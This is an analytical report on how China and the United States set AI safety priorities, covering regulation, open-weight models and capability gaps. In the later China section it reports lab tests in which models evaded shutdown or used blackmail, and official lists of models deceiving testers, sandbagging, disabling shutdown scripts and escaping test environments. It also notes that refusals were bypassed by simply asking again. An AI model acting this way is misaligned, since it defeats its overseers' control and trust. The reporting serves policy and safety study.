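# AI safety priorities in China and the United States: state control, commercial incentives, open weights and the race

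## What is being compared, and what "safety" means in each country

China and the United States build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people in each country often say that the other takes too little care with them. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the AI rules that Chinese regulators have written over the past four years the most extensive and detailed in the world. These rules began as a way to control information online. The United States relies more on safeguards that developers run themselves, and *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) links the limits of this approach to the spread of Chinese models. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, while most leading American developers sell access and keep the models to themselves.

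### Frontier, open-weight and closed models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can lose that label within months as better ones appear. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Whoever holds the weights decides who can use the model and on what terms.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a scale of access to AI models. Some developers let nobody outside the company use a model. Others offer it through a chatbot or an interface that lets outside programs send it requests, and a few let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes. In all these cases the model is closed, because the developer keeps control of the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People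 often loosely call these models "open source", although the developer usually withholds the training data and code.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers post their models, can take a file down, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it, run it on private machines and pass it on. The maker of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, fix a flaw for every customer at once or withdraw the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are out. Developers do train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can often remove the refusals with further training.

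The same openness also has benefits that closed models cannot offer. A company can run the model without sending its data to anyone, paying only for the computing, and no supplier can change or retire the version it depends on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs the weights.

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and the strongest closed models are American. Some American companies also release open weights. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019, Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and Amazon released the weights of a large model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026.

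### The main bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, and companies must file public AI services with it before launch. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes technical standards for AI. It had published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework by September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter on Chinese policy. The Ministry of Commerce controls exports. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the ministry had called in three developers to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under the industry ministry that advises on AI policy.

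Those three developers were Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, also builds AI models and set up a new safety department in autumn 2026. Z.ai, which is called Zhipu in China, makes the GLM models. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Moonshot makes the Kimi models.

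In the United States, the Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, including Chinese ones. States including California and New York have passed their own AI laws. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, develops the Llama family and newer models, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok.

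### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In December 2024, Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and the English version used both words. In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese political language, used the pledge to warn foreign readers against assuming that the word had only the English meaning they expected. In AI policy, *anquan* covers at least three concerns that a comparison has to distinguish.

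Content safety means controlling what a model outputs. A national standard that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025 lists 31 risks for developers to guard against. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity and endangering national security. Other risks on it would be familiar to developers in any country.

A different concern is the security of the state and its data. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that Chinese leaders fear the United States could turn American models against Chinese networks. The authorities have told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would let Americans watch what users do. The complaint does not concern what the models say or how dangerous they are in themselves.

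Safety also covers frontier risk, the chance of large-scale harm from highly capable AI. This includes AI helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also includes loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily restore it. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

Analysts disagree about how much weight that third concern carries. By 2025, Sheehan had argued that official uses of *anquan* were starting to include international worries about catastrophic AI. The China Media Project replied that political control still came first, and noted that 10 of the 17 companies behind the 2024 pledge had also contributed to the standard that lists "core socialist values" first. The order of the list supports that reading, but it does not show that officials ignore the rest, and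 the regulator issued its 2026 warnings after the criticism. Sheehan now says that regulators have taken tools built to control information and applied them to labels for AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, more tentatively, AI agents. On that account, officials have added frontier risk to their older concerns without replacing them.

### The American usage, and a case that divides the two

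In American debate, "AI safety" most often means frontier risk, and "security" means protecting computer systems or the nation. In practice the two overlap. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of safety and national security concerns. American developers also restrict some content, such as advice on suicide. But a government list of forbidden political opinions would conflict with American ideas of free speech, and few Americans would consider it a safety measure.

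In 2025 the China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of north-western China. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named no programme and answered that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, along with government-sponsored ones and a reminder about national unity. The reason is probably a set of sample test questions in which Uyghur cultural preservation is classed as "undermining national unity". A body involved in drafting the Chinese standard helped to write them. By that measure, a model that simply supplied a useful list would have failed a safety test, whereas an American tester would find nothing unsafe in the list and might well fault the evasive answer. The sample questions supplement the standard and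 have no legal force of their own, so they are better evidence of how its drafters think than of what an official would do in a given case.

A clean example in the other direction is harder to find. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, treat Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as a safety failure because the model can build working cyberattacks by itself and lacked meaningful safeguards against misuse. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, though CAISI had published its own assessment of the model's cyber abilities twelve days earlier. Beijing seems to have set a different threshold, at least until the summer. Writing in Tech Policy Press in August 2026, Webster inferred from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials had not seen an unacceptable risk in them. Since the Chinese regulator has itself begun to warn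 of frontier risks, this looks like a disagreement about how much danger is acceptable, which is less fundamental than the disagreement over the Uyghur question about what counts as danger.

### How far apart the models are

How urgent this is depends on how capable the freely available models are. Three measurements from the second half of 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. People also read these figures as the gap between the two countries, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. That reading is only roughly right, since the figures would not include a strong closed model from a Chinese company.

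*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, it finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so China leads in open-weight models by about three months.

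The other two measurements cover only hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares scores on a cybersecurity index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several tests. AISI tested models on its own tasks. Some were short exercises in a single skill. In others, a model had to break into a simulated network step by step. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

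| Measured by | Date | Ability | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Barry | 16 October 2026 | Cyber, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
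| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

Much of the spread comes from what each group measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months on general ability for the first part of 2026, but about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. AISI found a wider gap on long attacks than on short tasks. It trusts the long-attack results less because it had fewer of them and could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The scores behind Epoch's cyber index are also uneven, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some rest on only a few tests.

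The lag also depends on which date is used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the figure grew to 93 only because time passed without a better open-weight model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and using that date gives a lag of 52 days. Epoch published its cyber figure a week before that launch, so it does not include Kimi K3.1 Pro.

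Even indexes from the same firm can give different results. Willison noted that on a different Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. There is some reason to distrust the results most favorable to open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found them 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions, most likely because public questions end up in training data. American companies may also have reached a given score internally well before they released anything, which Raschka's method cannot detect. AISI's figures, however, may overstate the gap, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

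Chinese developers have stayed this close with much less hardware. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, compared with 72% to the United States. The lag matters for safety because, as AISI explains, it is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before an ability that a closed developer can monitor and restrict becomes available to anyone without those controls.

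### Four questions inside "is there a safety gap?"

There is no comparable scale for safety, partly because the phrase "safety gap" combines several things that require different evidence.

"AI safety priorities" can refer to what governments say in speeches, frameworks and talks with each other. These statements are easy to collect but not binding. Sheehan thinks they are still worth hearing, because a long conversation often makes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

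The two countries can also differ in their binding rules, meaning which duties a developer must meet and what happens if it does not. China has more AI regulation than the United States by Sheehan's account, but much of it grew out of content control. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of protection against a model that helps with a cyberattack.

One can also compare what companies do, including whether they test for dangerous abilities before release, whether they publish a safety framework (a policy stating which abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them), and what they hold back. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies worldwide that published or updated such a framework in 2025, mostly without a legal duty to do so. Sheehan judges that technical research on frontier safety is long established in the United States and newer in China, but he doubts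 that the American lead is secure.

The final comparison is of how the models behave, including what they refuse and how much effort it takes to get around a refusal. Outsiders can test this directly, and the results may not match a company's record on other measures. DeepSeek's R1 kept to the official line on Uyghur culture. A year later, when AISI gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

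## How the Chinese state sets safety priorities

China's filing procedure lets the state keep a public AI service off the market, so the test a model has to pass is good evidence of what officials insist on. They have written about loss of control and biological weapons mostly in other documents, which have no legal force.

### How a chatbot gets through filing

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to file if they offer the public in mainland China a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot. A company that develops a model for research, or uses one only in-house, does not have to file. A company that builds its product on a model another company has already filed usually goes through a lighter registration.

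The developer tests its own model or hires an outside assessor, then sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration's provincial office. It also submits its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the file and tries out the model, and the central administration in Beijing makes the final decision. In its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the think tank CAICT tells companies to finish the assessment and filing before launch and to put visible and hidden labels on the model's output.

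TC260, the standards committee, set the pass marks in a technical document in February 2024. The 2025 national standard is based on that document and lists the same 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, false information, other banned content |
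| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation, health, other |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets, business ethics, unfair competition, other |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal data, other |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine |

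Under the 2024 document, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first group and at least 20 for each of the others. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. People must also read at least 4,000 items of the training data, and at least 96% of those items must be clean.

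For a further test, on refusals, the developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should decline, and the model must decline at least 95% of those the assessors sample. The developer also writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. To pass, a chatbot therefore has to discuss politics in an acceptable way rather than avoid the subject.

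The first two groups, which cover political and social content, account for 17 of the 31 risks. None of the 31 is explicitly a frontier risk. A chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent would presumably fail under terrorism or national security, so a developer cannot ignore weapons entirely. But the assessors judge a sample of answers, without measuring how much the model could help a determined user or whether it would resist shutdown. In 2024, TC260 asked developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help with biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for these risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted that the final national standards on AI security, released in 2025, still dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

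The standard is formally voluntary, but the Cyberspace Administration judges filings against it, so a company that wants approval has little choice but to follow it.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, told state television in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. The national radio website, 央广网, carried the interview as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). His list suggests that filing mainly checks models before release, with much less follow-up on how well their safeguards hold later.

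### How loss of control entered official documents

Ng's *AI Policy in China* arranges the layers of Chinese AI policy from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Frontier risk entered policy through the non-binding layers. The statement that AI must always remain under human control goes back at least to ethical norms that a science ministry advisory committee published in 2021, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it in 2023.

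TC260 developed the idea further in version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 9 September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this version as a toolbox and a declaration of goals. The framework sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those arising from its use and those that indirectly affect society. It listed loss of control among the indirect risks, alongside job losses and the electricity use of data centres, and described it as an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control.

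Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, was more practical. TC260 added prevention of loss of control to its guiding principles and recommended measures such as kill switches and the ability to restore an earlier version of a model. It introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", based on where a system operates, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

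Two months later, on 24 November 2025, CAICT published a report that treated loss of control as much less urgent. According to Concordia AI's summary in *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT ranked risks by their potential harm, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. It gave top priority to severe harms that already occur in existing systems. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they are common but less damaging. Loss of control of a future, more general AI was a medium-to-low priority. CAICT rated its potential harm as very high but its near-term likelihood as low, and advised long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

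By that reasoning, the ranking should rise if new evidence raises the estimated likelihood. CAICT's own January 2026 report contains some such evidence. It describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and others in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs when facing replacement. These were laboratory scenarios designed to provoke such behaviour, so the percentages don't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

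On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time and gave his most detailed speech on AI so far. He called for AI to be "secure and controllable" and "always under human control". Near the end he spoke of the technology's "staggering speed" and the need to keep refining measures against loss of control. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) finds this language much stronger than normal for an official speech.

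"Controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy, however. In the 2010s, according to Sheehan, officials used it loosely for the state's control over AI technology. In the early 2020s it also came to cover the worry about humans losing control of AI, and officials now use it for control in industry as well. "Loss of control" has a similar range of meanings. Xi's phrase about human control is the standard one for the broad concern, so that part of the speech is fairly clear. His call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response is less clear, because China's first technical document on emergencies involving generative AI was mostly about harmful content, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering with models.

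On 14 September 2026, two months after the speech, TC260 published version 3.0. Its principle on loss of control repeats Xi's sentence almost word for word, including the list of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Sheehan had predicted that people throughout the system would use Xi's words to advance their own goals, and the drafters appear to have done so. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Cyberspace Administration's own data and technology centre among the drafting bodies.

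TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more detailed than the speech. It lists models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide what they can do or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. Some models broke out of the test environment and into real systems while trying to raise their test scores. The preface also raises the possibility that AI is starting to speed up its own improvement and could advance beyond people's ability to predict and control it.

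TC260 classed most of this behaviour as an inherent flaw of models, alongside false answers and weak safeguards. In 2024 the committee treated loss of control as an extreme possibility, but by 2026 it was describing faults that testers had already seen. That casts doubt on the low likelihood on which CAICT based its ranking. But CAICT and TC260 answer to different parts of the government, so the contrast does not prove that officials as a whole have reordered their priorities.

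### Biology and open weights

Attention to biological weapons has been less steady. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework both mention that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but CAICT's November 2025 report left these weapons out. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. In a white paper on arms control published three days later, the government called the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals an increasingly prominent risk, but did not mention AI in the sections on nuclear and biological weapons. China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety, which may explain the focus on chemicals.

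Experts close to the regulator were already going further. In November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, proposed that countries jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive work on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology. About 40 Chinese and foreign specialists contributed. But the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, so Concordia AI concluded that experts rather than political leaders were driving the discussion. That makes the regulator's own warning about biology, which Concordia AI reported on 10 September 2026, more significant than another expert paper.

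Open weights limit how effective any of these warnings can be. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, warns that people can retrain a model to remove its safety measures and then use it to get past technical barriers to dangerous biological material.

TC260's treatment of open weights has changed as the models have developed. Version 1.0 dealt mainly with how flaws in a base model pass to products built on it. Version 2.0 added that open release could help criminals train harmful models. Version 3.0 compares the safeguards on open and closed models even-handedly. It notes that safeguards on open models can be removed and that the developer cannot repair copies. It also lists problems with closed models, whose safeguards are designed by the developer alone, hard for outsiders to check and impossible for users to adjust. An American safety researcher would probably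 recognise both sets of problems but give more weight to those of open models.

CAICT's researchers wrote in their January report that simple protections on the developer's side are hard to apply to open-source AI. In November 2025, they had published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, rating two as high risk and nine as medium risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

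Xi's speech still contained one line in favour of open release, a call to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Sheehan reads it as a restatement of existing policy, since the 2023 initiative had a very similar line. He would have expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership had fully settled on open release, because open models are China's best selling point abroad. Xi also quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to change, which left him room to alter the policy. CNAS points out that the Commerce Ministry's talks with developers about limiting foreign access had become public nine days before the speech.

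### What binds a developer

The frameworks are not binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made this point about version 2.0, but suggested that it could preview later technical standards and perhaps regulations. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is not mandatory either, but gives regulators a yardstick for judging a company (reprinted by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

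TC260's content test began as a technical document, became a national standard and now helps decide, as part of the filing process, whether a chatbot can launch. The committee could do the same with its material on loss of control, which already includes a scheme for grading risks and an appendix on managing AI agents. So far, filing has no equivalent test for frontier risk.

The AI clause that lawmakers added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new binding duties for developers and did not address specific dangers such as cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A regulation of April 2026 does require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. How much protection this gives will depend on supporting standards,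 which CAICT and another institute plan to write.

China also has no comprehensive AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have each drafted one, but two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against passing such a law for now. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the drafts, wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have explicit power to suspend the development or use of an AI system that poses an extreme risk. His proposal shows that a leading specialist thinks existing law does not give the government this power clearly enough. Officials can pressure a company informally, but that works only if they notice the danger in time.

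### Quick action on agents and companions

The state can act quickly when a product spreads before there are rules for it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer and accounts, became popular in China in early 2026. In February the industry ministry warned that badly configured copies could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks, and other cybersecurity authorities also issued warnings.

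By spring TC260 had begun to turn this reaction into standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the committee's 90-page report on agents, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The threats are mostly practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Such measures would help guard against loss of control, whether or not the drafters intended this.

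The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI companions in December 2025 and issued the final, binding version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, ban companies from offering minors virtual partners, virtual family members or other simulated intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use companion services, and providers must offer different modes for different age groups.

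The same rules became easier on companies in other respects. The draft covered all human-like AI, but the final version covers only services that provide continuous emotional interaction, which excludes products such as tutoring bots. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation when a user showed signs of suicidal thinking. The final version instead requires the provider to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or an emergency contact. Officials stayed firm on protecting children but relaxed duties that would have been hard for companies to carry out at scale.

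### CnAISDA

Foreign governments looking for a Chinese counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute usually find the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that leading Chinese institutions launched it at the French AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as that counterpart. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, including Tsinghua University and CAICT. Its members do research, hold events and represent China in international discussions of AI safety.

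In China, the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries regulate AI. CnAISDA cannot write rules, approve a filing or order a company to hand over a model for testing, so its promises are weak evidence of what the Cyberspace Administration will require at home. The British and American institutes do not license models either, but each is a government office whose own staff test them.

Its future is also uncertain. In September 2025 Geopolitechs expected a new international organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety. The new organisation opened in Shanghai in July 2026, but Xi's speech linked it mainly to helping developing countries build up their own AI, which is different from evaluating dangerous models.

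### Does state control make China more careful?

According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, many Chinese specialists consider their system fairly comprehensive, with several agencies covering different parts of the industry. Some ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework. China's filing requirement partly supports their view, because companies have to show officials a model before the public can use it. An agency that can refuse a launch over political content could also refuse one over the risk of cyberattacks.

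The duty to file applies only to public services, so a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and runs it only on its own computers does not have to file, even though a loss-of-control accident could well begin there. Publishing weights for users abroad is also different from offering a service in mainland China. The hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 alarmed Anthropic's researchers. Z.ai released the model in stages, but the content test would not have required it to.

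State control also means that the state's economic goals influence safety priorities. In version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", while treating risk prevention as the starting point and aim of governance. Officials made that trade-off in practice when they included concessions in the companion rules. A government that wants AI throughout its economy has its own reasons to accept risk, even when it has power over companies.

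The filing test fits much better with the rival view that state control directs care towards political stability. The first group of risks has the most questions, and the refusal test checks that a model refuses some political questions and answers others. CAICT found that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

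Political stability explains only some of China's safety priorities, though. It does not explain why officials worried about children forming attachments to virtual partners, or why CAICT measured how easily an amateur could get attack code. Officials appear to take a wide range of harms seriously, and to act fastest on those that are already visible and that they have long regulated.

China's filing standard does not test how good a model is at hacking. A model that is very good at it could probably launch as long as it answered political questions correctly and refused enough of the obviously harmful requests. This suggests that state control has not made China careful in general, because a generally careful state would have a binding rule that stopped such a model or at least required a test of its abilities. For now, a developer's caution about frontier risk depends on its own judgement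 and on informal pressure from officials.

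## How American governments set safety priorities

No federal law requires an American developer to register a frontier model, test it for dangerous abilities or get permission before releasing it. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department used powers meant for export control to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest model three days after launch. Developers also have voluntary testing agreements with the federal government, and California and New York have passed binding laws on developers.

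### What developers owe the federal government

President Biden's 2023 order on AI briefly imposed one federal duty, requiring the developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, calling it overly burdensome (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

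The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out what the new administration wanted instead. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarizes its three pillars as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and leadership in international AI diplomacy. The plan's safety measures mostly concerned national security. Federal testers would examine whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The plan also recommended more research on how to understand and control AI systems. Its instructions and recommendations are addressed to agencies, so it places no duty on developers.

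Policy became more cautious after Anthropic's Mythos models showed how well AI could find flaws in software. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary procedure through which a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together.

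Only hacking ability counts towards that designation. A model that could help make a pathogen or that resisted shutdown would not qualify on those grounds.

Officials finished the framework in early August and briefed companies on it, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The public does not know the threshold, which models are covered or who the trusted partners are. Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune (2026) they worried that a few dominant firms were shaping rules that would favour closed models. The administration later declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There is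 a good case for hiding the test questions, since developers could train their models on them, but the case for hiding the list of partners is weaker.

### The federal testers

In 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reported that he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but also said the center would keep commercial AI secure.

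By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), federal bodies now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, a term that some experts find more aspirational than accurate. The name therefore does not mean that the center studies only machines more intelligent than people.

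The center has no power to demand a model or stop a release. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also evaluates Chinese models, including for hidden backdoors. Although it is the main civilian testing body, its job also includes promoting the industry it tests by resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

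OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the US government since 2024. On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to match the Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Testers can examine a model before and after its release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply a version with reduced or no safeguards. If a model refuses every dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do once someone got past the refusals.

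The White House has become more involved in this work. In June, officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The pause may have been partial or brief, since NIST lists the center's published assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June. In October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about the center's independence. If the people who test a model report to those who negotiate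 its release, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a finding is technical or political.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

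The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

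Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection against retaliation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the amended law drops the ban and largely follows California's.

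| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, later amended |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
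| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office in the financial regulator |

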